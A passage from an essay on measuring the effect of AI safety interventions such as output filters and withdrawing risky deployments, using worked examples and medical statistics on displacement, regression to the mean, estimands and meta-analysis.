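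Over the six years, this comes to about 500 fewer suicides with co-proxamol. Projecting the trend greatly changed the estimate because these deaths were already falling before 2005. They averaged 228 a year from 1998 to 2004 and 51 a year from 2005 to 2010. Comparing only the two averages would have credited the withdrawal with about 1,060 fewer deaths, about twice as many.

Patients did switch to other painkillers, with prescriptions of co-codamol, another combination painkiller, rising by 23% and those of paracetamol by 16%. But the substitutes were far less deadly. By the table's projections, there were about 33 suicides per million prescriptions of co-proxamol and 3.8 per million of the seven alternatives. If patients had replaced every lost co-proxamol prescription with an average alternative, the table's figures would imply about 2 more deaths a quarter from the alternatives, compared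 with 21 fewer from co-proxamol.

That estimate of 2 could be too low, because the people who took co-proxamol may have been at greater risk than other patients whatever they took. The interval for the other painkillers allows for this, since it extends to 16 more deaths a quarter, which would cancel three quarters of the benefit. The last row doesn't show whether people turned to other methods altogether, because its estimated change is uncertain by about 90 in either direction, which is too imprecise to detect a fall of 21.

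Ireland withdrew the same drug all at once in January 2006. *Use of analgesics in intentional drug overdose presentations to hospital* found that overdoses involving it were 84% lower over the next three years, while sales of similar prescription painkillers rose by 48% between 2005 and 2006. According to Hawton and colleagues, non-fatal overdoses of other painkillers rose in Ireland too, but by much less than overdoses of the withdrawn drug fell.

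### Getting around a ban

People who lose access to an AI product may not need a substitute if they can regain access. On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used public GitHub records to compare the daily work of software developers in Italy with that of developers in Austria and France.

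Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of releasing software fell by about half during the first two business days, then returned close to normal over the next three. Because releases are rare, the size of the drop is very uncertain, with a range of about 9% to 91% based on the published standard error. Three other measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did any measure for developers with no listed organisation.

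Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined web searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and use of Tor, a tool for anonymous browsing. They compared Italy with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of other EU countries that had followed the same trend as Italy before the ban. Interest in these tools rose significantly. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that developers lost output because they spent time getting around the ban, and recovered once they had done so.

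Developers might also have switched to other chatbots. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) notes that Claude and Bard remained accessible, and that Italy lifted the ban in late April. Neither study counted harmful incidents, but both explanations for the recovery would complicate such a count. If an Italian used ChatGPT through a server in France, OpenAI could record any incident as French. Italy's count would then fall to zero and France's would rise without making anyone safer.

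*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) looked directly for displacement between websites that host sexual deepfakes. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest, shut down in May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a bill to make publishing such images a federal crime. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked posts on three other forums. They built a synthetic control for each from the forum's other kinds of pornography, which should share any general growth in the site's traffic. Deepfake activity rose above the control on all three forums.

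The timing is only partly consistent with displacement, because the rise on one of the forums began before the bill passed. AI image tools were also improving during these months, which would increase deepfakes faster than other pornography whether or not MrDeepfakes had closed. The study measured gains on three sites but did not compare them with the posts lost from MrDeepfakes. It is therefore good evidence that the closure and the bill did not suppress deepfakes on those forums, but weaker evidence that MrDeepfakes users had moved there.

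### Displacement in the running example

So far the running example has assumed that users of a pulled deployment have no incidents anywhere else. Suppose instead that each pulled deployment's users move to another model and have $r$ incidents a month there. The pull rule removes a fifth of deployments for nine months, so the total becomes

$$2.16 + 0.2 \times 9 \times r = 2.16 + 1.8r.$$

| Incidents a month on the other model | Total per original deployment | Averted, compared with no measure |
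|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 3.60 |
| 0.2 | 2.52 | 3.24 |
| 0.4 | 2.88 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 5.76 | 0 |
| 3 | 7.56 | −1.80 |

The pull rule matches the filter only if the affected users have 0.4 incidents a month after withdrawal. If they have 2 a month, the same rate as before, the rule averts nothing, although the developer's own records still show 2.16. Above 2, the rule does more harm than leaving the deployments in place.

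The value of $r$ depends on how many users move to the new model and how dangerous it is for them. If the new model is as dangerous as the old one, the pull rule loses its advantage over the filter once a fifth of the lost use moves to it. With co-proxamol, nearly all the lost use could move without undoing the benefit, because the alternatives had about a ninth of the death rate per prescription. Here, a rate one ninth as high would be 0.22 a month, and the pull rule would still do better than the filter.

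A fair comparison counts displacement against the filter as well as the pull rule. A user whose request the filter blocks can take it to another model, much as Grok's users could go from X to the app. If a quarter of the incidents that the filter averts happen elsewhere, the filter's total rises from 2.88 to 3.60. The pull rule then has the lower total as long as its own displaced users have fewer than 0.8 incidents a month.

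Withdrawal can also cause harm directly. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2026, people who depended on the model for company lost access to it. A count of incidents in GPT-4o conversations would miss any distress this caused, because the distress would come after those conversations had ended. An analyst would have to follow these people, find out whether they replaced the model with a newer one, a competitor's product or nothing, and ask how they fared. In the example, the weight given to each withdrawal, which had a break-even value of 3.6 incidents, would include this harm.

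### Products pulled after a spike

Developers and regulators tend to act when incidents are unusually frequent. Part of any spike is usually due to chance and unlikely to recur, so the next count tends to be lower even if nobody does anything. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose the developer in the example suspends every deployment that has three or more incidents in its first month, then brings the model back unchanged a month later. If incidents arrive independently, about 6.5% of deployments will be suspended, and they will have averaged 3.7 incidents in that first month. Nearly all of them are high-risk deployments, whose long-run average is 2 incidents a month. When they return, they will average 2.0 incidents a month, 46% fewer than in their first month, and the developer may well believe that the pause caused the fall.

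If the developer instead switches on the filter in these deployments, their average will fall from 3.7 to 1.0, an apparent reduction of 73%, although the filter only halves the underlying rate. With several earlier months of data, the developer could avoid this error by leaving out the month that triggered the decision and comparing the later rate with the average for the other earlier months.

The surge on X was far too large to be chance, but a craze can lead to the same mistake. Conger and colleagues trace the surge to 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. If users had grown bored and returned to their earlier habits, the volume would have fallen by 93%, from 489,000 images a day to 35,000. That is more than the 78% fall calculated above for the paywall. Comparing the peak with the following week would therefore count any decline that would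 have happened anyway as an effect of the paywall.

### What a comparison series can correct

A *comparison series* tracks an outcome that the intervention didn't affect but that would respond to the same outside events. If it falls along with the outcome the intervention targeted, the intervention probably isn't the reason. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* reports that deaths from paracetamol in England and Wales peaked at 8.8 per million people in 1997, shortly before new regulations, and had fallen to 5.3 by 2004. The study also tabulates antidepressant deaths and non-drug suicides. A similar fall in those deaths would suggest a general decline in suicide that the regulations didn't cause.

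A comparison series can correct for holidays, user growth, or changes in how readily the press reports incidents, provided that these affect both series equally. It doesn't correct for regression to the mean unless it had a spike for the same reason. In the example, the average over all unfiltered deployments stays at 0.48 incidents a month, so comparing the suspended deployments with that average would still show the false 46% improvement. The developer needs to compare them with deployments that also had three or more incidents in the first month but that it did not suspend. Their rate would also fall by 46%, so the apparent benefit of the pause would disappear.

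The series must also be one that displaced users don't join. Suppose a competitor has 100 deployments with the same mix of risks as the developer's 100, and each company has 48 incidents a month. The developer applies the pull rule, and the users of its 20 high-risk deployments move to the competitor, where they have incidents at the same rate as before. The developer's count falls by 40 a month and the competitor's rises by 40. Subtracting the competitor's change from the developer's gives an apparent benefit of 80 incidents a month, although the true benefit is zero.

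Hawton and colleagues found no change in total prescriptions of the seven alternative painkillers, but this is weak evidence that few patients switched. Prescriptions of one of the seven, the group that includes ibuprofen, were falling sharply because of an unrelated safety scare. Prescriptions of the other six rose by 15%.

For Grok, images that showed no people might serve as a comparison. They came from the same account during the same craze, and the block on undressing real people did not apply to them. If their number held steady while images of undressed people disappeared, users losing interest would be a poor explanation for the drop. This comparison couldn't isolate the effect of the paywall, which took effect for every kind of image on the same day.

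## When two interventions can be compared

Suppose one developer reports that a filter cut incidents by 50%, and another reports that a pull rule cut them by 62.5%. The larger reduction shows that the pull rule is better only if both developers estimated the same target effect, on the same unit of deployment, over the same length of time. They must also have defined and detected incidents in the same way, and measured exposure in the same way over a similar mix of uses. Any withdrawal rule that isn't being tested must be the same in both studies. Both studies must also use the same boundary of counting, meaning whether they include incidents on other models that users turn to.

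### The effect, the unit and the incident

Janvin and colleagues list six quantities that a group of statisticians proposed for trials with repeated events and deaths. A press release could call the AI equivalent of nearly any of them "incidents prevented". One developer might estimate the pull rule's total effect and report 3.60 incidents averted per deployment, while another estimates its controlled direct effect and reports none. Neither developer has made a mistake, but a reader comparing the pull rule with the filter, which averts 2.88, would choose the pull rule only if given the first figure.

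Two principal stratum effects may not be comparable even when both studies use the term correctly. As shown earlier, the filter's effect of 2.88 covers every deployment and the pull rule's effect of 0 covers only the low-risk ones, so the two figures describe different sets of customers.

Whether the unit of analysis is the installation or the customer matters when large customers respond differently from small ones. Suppose a filter averts 1 incident a year in each of a hospital chain's 90 installations, and 6 a year in each of ten independent clinics with one installation apiece. The average is 1.5 per installation, but 5.5 if each customer's rate per installation counts equally. *Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* defines both averages for trials that randomise whole hospitals or clinics, and notes that they agree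 when the effect doesn't depend on size. The unit also determines what counts as a withdrawal. If the chain uninstalls the model at one site, an analyst who follows installations records a withdrawal, while one who follows customers records a small restriction.

The definition of an incident can change a safeguard's apparent effect as well as the number of incidents counted. In multiple sclerosis trials, according to Akacha and colleagues, a new relapse generally has to begin at least 30 days after the previous one. Suppose high-risk deployments have 2 incidents a month without the filter and 1 with it. A developer who applied a similar rule would count about 0.67 and 0.5. The filter would appear to cut incidents by 25% rather than 50%, because the rule discards a larger share of incidents when they are more frequent.

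Differences in detection can hide an effect completely. If a filter halves incidents, but its logging also raises the share the developer hears about from 40% to 80%, the developer will record 2.3 incidents per deployment both with and without the filter and conclude that it does nothing.

### The date on which the ranking changes

In the running example, the filter works from the first day, but the pull rule does nothing until the end of month 3. After $t$ months, the filter's count is $0.24t$. From the end of month 3, the pull rule's count is $1.44 + 0.08(t-3)$. The two counts are equal at 7.5 months.

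| Incidents per deployment by month | 3 | 6 | 7.5 | 12 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.72 | 1.44 | 1.80 | 2.88 | 5.76 |
| Pull rule | 1.44 | 1.68 | 1.80 | 2.16 | 3.12 |

The filter would look better in a six-month study and the pull rule in a one-year study, even with the same deployments and no error in either study. The pooled rate in service starts to favour the pull rule later than the count does, at about 9.4 months. At month 8, therefore, the pull rule has the lower count (1.84 against 1.92) but the higher pooled rate (0.26 a month against 0.24). The average deployment rates stay at 0.24 for the filter and 0.48 for the pull rule however long the study lasts.

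Akacha and colleagues treat the length of follow-up as part of the outcome's definition and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, though some reasons for choosing a length are better than others. Asthma trials often last a year because attacks vary with the seasons, and a study of robotaxis and school buses would need a full school year for the same reason. A developer that chooses the length after seeing the results can often choose which intervention looks better. Publishing the count for every month prevents this and lets readers see when one intervention's count overtakes the other's.

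### A product pulled early and one kept all year

Follow-up can differ even when two studies end on the same day, if one product leaves service sooner. Suppose two identical products would each have 1 incident a month per deployment for the first three months and 0.2 a month afterwards, as customers learn to avoid the worst faults. One developer withdraws its product from every deployment at the end of month 3, and the other keeps its product running for 12 months. The first product has 3 incidents per deployment in 3 months, a rate of 1.0 a month. The second has 4.8 in 12 months, a rate of 0.4 a month.

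The formula for the pooled rate shows where the difference comes from. Let $s_k$ be the share of deployments in service in month $k$, and $r_k$ the number of incidents that month per deployment in service. Then

$$\text{pooled rate} = \frac{\sum_k s_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}.$$

The pooled rate is thus an average of the monthly rates, weighted by how many deployments are still running. The pulled product's average covers only its three worst months, while the average for the product kept all year also includes nine better months. If the product kept all year were twice as dangerous at every age, with 2 incidents a month for three months and then 0.4, its rate would be 0.8, and it would still look safer than the pulled one.

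Comparing the products at the same age solves the problem here, since both have a rate of 1.0 in their first three months. Some standard models don't make this comparison. Akacha and colleagues describe a common one, the basic negative binomial model, which assumes that each patient's event rate stays constant. An analyst who used it to project the pulled product's incidents over a full year would get 12 instead of 4.8. Akacha and colleagues also describe a model that lets the rate change over time, but it requires stronger assumptions about why patients stop treatment.

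Rising rates cause the opposite error. *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* simulates an event rate that rises over five years. In one scenario, the treatment halved the hazard of death and had no effect on the recurrent event, but the while-alive results still clearly differed between the two groups. In another, the treatment cut the event rate by a quarter and the hazard of death by 80%. The two groups' curves crossed at about year 4, so whether the treatment looked helpful or harmful depended on when the study ended.

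### The filter under two withdrawal rules

The filter's effect also depends on what happens to deployments for reasons other than the filter. For example, two studies of the same filter could take place at companies with different withdrawal policies.

| Withdrawal rule, with and without the filter | No filter | Filter | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No withdrawals | 5.76 | 2.88 | 2.88 | 0.50 |
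| High-risk deployments pulled at month 3 | 2.16 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.50 |

Each row is a fair comparison because the rule is the same with and without the filter. The ratios agree across rows even though the differences vary, so a company can predict its own results by multiplying the ratio by its own count without the filter. The difference doesn't transfer between companies, but it measures how much harm the filter prevents at each one.

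Comparing across rows gives wrong estimates of the filter's effect. A company with the filter but no pull rule has 2.88 incidents per deployment, and one with the pull rule but no filter has 2.16, so the filter seems to raise incidents by a third. A company with both has 1.08 and a company with neither has 5.76, so crediting the filter with the whole difference makes it seem to prevent 81% of incidents.

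As shown earlier, the ratio carries over only because this filter halves the rate in every deployment.

Some other ratios can change even when a safeguard works equally well everywhere. Remiro-Azócar and Gorst-Rasmussen (2024), in *Broad versus narrow research questions in evidence synthesis*, raise this problem for odds ratios and hazard ratios. The odds of an incident are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose half of all deployments have an 80% chance of an incident in a given month, the other half have a 20% chance, and a safeguard halves the odds in both. The chances fall to 67% and 11%, so the average falls from 50% to 39%. A study of all the deployments would find an odds ratio of 0.64, while a study of only one kind would find 0.50, even though the safeguard has the same effect on the odds in every deployment.

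They recommend differences in means or risks as less vulnerable to this problem. In the running example, however, the difference varies more than the ratio between deployments, because the filter averts 1 incident a month in a high-risk deployment and only 0.05 in a low-risk one. A ratio of average counts doesn't have the odds ratio's flaw, so it is the better choice when a safeguard removes a fixed share of incidents. Before relying on the ratio, an analyst should compare it across risk levels to check that the share is fixed.

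### Exposure and the boundary of counting

Two incident rates can be compared directly only if they have the same denominator. If a conversation averages five messages, 12 incidents per million messages is the same rate as 60 per million conversations, but a reader who sees only the numbers will think one product is five times as dangerous as the other.

Lin and colleagues propose a checklist for comparing deployed AI systems, which they call an *evaluation contract*. The evaluator starts from the claim, then records what the measured outcome represents, the opportunities for it to occur, the conditions of deployment, how events enter the data, and who controls the data and the comparison. The last item should be added to the conditions above, because the operator usually has the best exposure records and also an interest in the result. But none of the five items covers systems that leave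 service partway through, so two developers could satisfy all of them and still make either of the false comparisons between withdrawal rules. Lin and colleagues present the contract as a concept that nobody has yet turned into a working protocol.

An incident count can cover one model, every model its users turn to, or every alternative, including those without AI. Mengesha and colleagues favour the widest count for a full analysis, which would also subtract any harm that AI prevents by replacing something worse. If a hospital uninstalls its model and doctors go back to typing notes, this count includes their typing errors as a harm of the withdrawal. Counting more widely for one measure than for another favours the measure with the narrower count. For example, a developer might count incidents on other models when users switch because of the filter, but not when they switch because of the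 pull rule.

### Which effects need which conditions

Whatever the target effect, two interventions can be compared only if they use the same unit, the same boundary, and the same definition and detection of incidents. The other requirements depend on the target effect. In the table, "withdrawal rule" means any withdrawal rule except one being tested.

| | Length of follow-up | Exposure measure | Mix of uses | Withdrawal rule |
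|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Must match | Only the size of deployments must match | Must match at launch | Must match |
| Pooled rate in service | Must match | Must match | Must match throughout | Must match |
| Average deployment rate | Can differ if rates are constant | Must match | Must match throughout | Can differ if rates are constant and incidents don't trigger withdrawal |
| Controlled direct effect | Must match | Only the size of deployments must match | Must match at launch | Can differ |
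| Separable effect of the filter | Must match | Only the size of deployments must match | Must match at launch | Must match |

The first row has "at launch" because a later change in the mix of uses may be part of the intervention's effect. A ban on risky uses is meant to change the mix, so the total effect should include the result of that change. But the same change introduces error into a rate meant to describe how safe each use is.

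The controlled direct effect can be used to compare interventions with different withdrawal rules because it is defined as if nothing were withdrawn, but it requires the extra assumptions described earlier. The average deployment rate has the weakest requirements about time, but only under conditions that a developer would have to check in its own records.

### Standardising to a common mix or rule

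When two studies don't match, an analyst can sometimes recalculate both results as if they did, which is called *standardisation*. This is simplest when the studies differ in their mix of uses, for example when two models both draft letters and sort patients by urgency, but in different proportions.

| Incidents per 1,000 uses | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | 1 | 2 |
| Sorting patients | 10 | 12 |
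| Share of uses that are drafting | 50% | 90% |
| Overall, as used | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Overall, if both did 50% drafting | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Overall, if both did 90% drafting | 1.9 | 3.0 |

Model A is safer at both tasks but has the higher overall incident rate because its customers use it more for the dangerous one. If both models are compared on the same mix of tasks, Model A has the lower rate. The size of the gap still depends on the mix, with Model B's rate 27% higher than Model A's at one mix and 58% higher at the other. If each model were safer at a different task, the mix could also determine which one ranked as safer overall, so a hospital should use the mix it expects to have.

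The calculation needs incident counts and exposure for each kind of use, and both models must have been used for each kind. It fails after a ban on risky uses because those uses no longer have any exposure, so the analyst can compare only the uses that remain. In the earlier example, the remaining uses have the same incident rate before and after the ban.

For a withdrawal rule, the analyst picks a common pattern of service and applies it to both studies. The analyst has to standardise the rates separately for high-risk and low-risk deployments, then combine them in the deployments' original proportions. Applying the same weights $s_k$ to each study's overall monthly rates isn't enough. In the running example, equal weights for every month would give the pull rule 0.195 incidents a month and the filter 0.24, because only low-risk deployments are left under the pull rule from month 4.

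Adding withdrawals to a study is much easier than removing them. To see how the filter would perform alongside the pull rule, an analyst can take the filter's logs and delete everything in high-risk deployments after month 3. This lowers the incident count from 2.88 to 1.08 and requires no projection. For a third-incident rule, the analyst would cut off each deployment's log at its third incident. Removing the pull rule from a study that used it would require estimating the incidents that would have happened in the nine months after withdrawal. The best rule to apply to both studies is therefore usually the strictest one that either used.

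Medical researchers can't cut off records like this, so *Model-Assisted Causal Inference for the Treatment Effect on Recurrent Events* reweights patients, as described earlier for separable effects. A developer would need similar weights if managers decided on withdrawals without following a written rule. With either method, the analyst must assume that customers behave the same whether or not they know their deployment could be withdrawn.

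Standardising to a common withdrawal rule also changes the question being answered. It removes the pull rule's effect, so the filter always looks better. That is the right result for someone asking how safe the model is in use, but it would mislead a regulator who wants to know whether pulling deployments reduces harm.

### Pooling studies that treated withdrawal differently

A *meta-analysis* combines several studies into one estimate, usually by averaging their results with more weight on the more precise ones. This works poorly if the studies estimated different effects. Suppose one study reports the pull rule's total effect, 3.60 incidents averted, and an equally precise one reports its controlled direct effect, which is zero. Their average, 1.80, is not a good estimate of either effect. If the rule pulled only one high-risk deployment in 20, the two effects would be 0.18 and 0, and their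 average, 0.09, would be close to both.

Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in cancer trials where control patients switch to the experimental drug. In simulations from *Estimands and Their Implications for Evidence Synthesis for Oncology* (2024), pooling trials that targeted one effect with trials that targeted another gave estimates that might match neither. Bias is most likely when switching is common. The study is narrow and includes no real example.

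Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues (2025) give an example from diabetes in *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials*. They compared high doses of two drugs, semaglutide and dulaglutide. No trial had tested these doses against each other, so they linked three trials through the lower doses they shared. Each trial had reported two effects: the effect estimated as if no patient had stopped treatment early or taken an additional "rescue" drug, and the effect regardless of whether patients did either.

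| Extra weight loss with semaglutide 2.0 mg | If nobody stopped or took a rescue drug | Regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with dulaglutide 3.0 mg | 3.58 kg | 2.92 kg |
| Compared with dulaglutide 4.5 mg | 2.88 kg | 2.22 kg |

Semaglutide does better with or without the later results, but including them shrinks its advantage by about a fifth. Patients become more alike once they stop their assigned drugs. Patients on the weaker treatment are also more likely to need a rescue drug, which narrows the gap further. An AI trial that follows customers after a suspension could show the same pattern if both groups switch to the same older model.

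The three trials used different labels for the effect estimated as if nobody had stopped treatment. It was "de-jure" in one trial, "efficacy" in another and "hypothetical" or "trial product" in the third, and the analysts had to read the statistical plans to find that these were the same. Two trials measured weight at week 40 and the third at week 36. Only one trial listed a change of dose as an event to track, so the analysts could not tell how often doses changed in the other two.

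Remiro-Azócar and Gorst-Rasmussen argue for narrow pooling, in which only studies with the same target effect go into the average, mainly because decisions are specific. A health service that can't offer the experimental drug learns little from a trial in which half the control group switched to it. Likewise, a trial whose suspended customers all fell back on a safer model would be a poor guide for a company whose customers have no such model. ICH E9(R1) also warns against a "naïve comparison between data sources" that ignores what each one estimated.

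The case for broad pooling is mostly practical, and the same two statisticians set out much of it. Narrow questions leave fewer studies, and sometimes none that link the treatments being compared. Meta-analysts seldom choose how the original trials collected their data. Stating a question precisely also requires technical language that can make the result harder for decision-makers to follow. Pooling everything, listing the likely biases and lowering one's confidence accordingly is simple. Randomised studies of AI safeguards are scarce, so insisting on identical withdrawal rules could leave every meta-analysis with a single study.

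Even defenders of narrow pooling disagree about which effect to choose. Germany's assessment institute opposes effects that assume an event does not happen, because in practice it does and because estimating them takes assumptions that no one can test. NICE, which advises the health service in England and Wales, accepts that they can be useful. Remiro-Azócar and Gorst-Rasmussen agree with NICE, and think an untestable estimate of the right quantity can be more useful than a secure estimate of a different one. Both work for Novo Nordisk, which makes semaglutide, though the drug did better under both approaches in the later study.

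Results that count all outcomes, whether or not people stop treatment, also have a weakness, because they depend on how often people stop. In the three diabetes trials, 7% to 17% of patients on the relevant doses stopped early. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues cite figures of about 20% after a year in European practice and 50% in the United States and Israel. Likewise, a total effect from a study that withdrew a fifth of deployments may be far from the effect at a company that withdraws half.

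A broad pool of studies is reasonable for finding out whether filters have any effect, or why results vary. For choosing between a filter and a withdrawal rule, the pool should be narrow, and studies should publish more than one effect so that it isn't empty. If some studies report two effects and others only one, *multivariate meta-analysis* can use the relationship between the two effects to combine all the studies. Better still, studies could publish monthly incident rates and the share of deployments in service, separately for each risk level. Anyone could then calculate the incident count and the pooled rate under any withdrawal rule at least as strict as the original.

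### A form for reporting an effect

*Doubly robust estimation of while-alive estimands in individually-randomized and cluster-randomized trials* recommends reporting the event count and the survival time alongside their ratio. A worked example in *Restricted mean time lost for survival and competing risks data using mets* (2026), a guide to a statistics package, reports all three for one group of patients: 1.9 events over three years (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 2.2), 2.8 years alive (2.7 to 2.9), and a ratio of about 0.68 events a year. The survival time shows that almost everyone survived, which readers could not tell from the rate alone.

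For AI, the form also needs withdrawals and displacement. It should open with the conditions of the comparison. In the running example:

- **Unit:** one customer's installation, a fifth of them high-risk
- **Follow-up:** 12 months from launch
- **Incidents:** all harmful events, from complete logs
- **Exposure:** months in service at normal use
- **Other withdrawals:** none
- **Boundary:** the developer's own model, then every model its users turn to

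In the results below, $q$ is the share of the incidents averted by the filter that happen on another model instead, and $r$ is the number of incidents a month that users of a withdrawn deployment have elsewhere.

| Per deployment | No measure | Filter | Pull rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents by month 6 | 2.88 | 1.44 | 1.68 |
| Incidents by month 12 | 5.76 | 2.88 | 2.16 |
| Months in service | 12 | 12 | 10.2 |
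| Share withdrawn | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Reason for withdrawal | None | None | High risk; written rule, end of month 3 |
| Pooled rate per month | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.212 |
| Average deployment rate per month | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Incidents displaced to other models | 0 | 2.88$q$ | 1.8$r$ |
| Incidents on all models by month 12 | 5.76 | 2.88 + 2.88$q$ | 2.16 + 1.8$r$ |

A real report would add a confidence interval to every estimate and state how many logs were missing. It would also replace $q$ and $r$ with measured values, which few developers could supply today. A developer that hasn't followed its former users should write "not measured" in those cells, since a zero would mean it had looked and found nothing. Readers can still use the last row to test their own guesses for $q$ and $r$. After 12 months, the pull rule has the lower total whenever $r$ is below $0.4 + 1.6q$.
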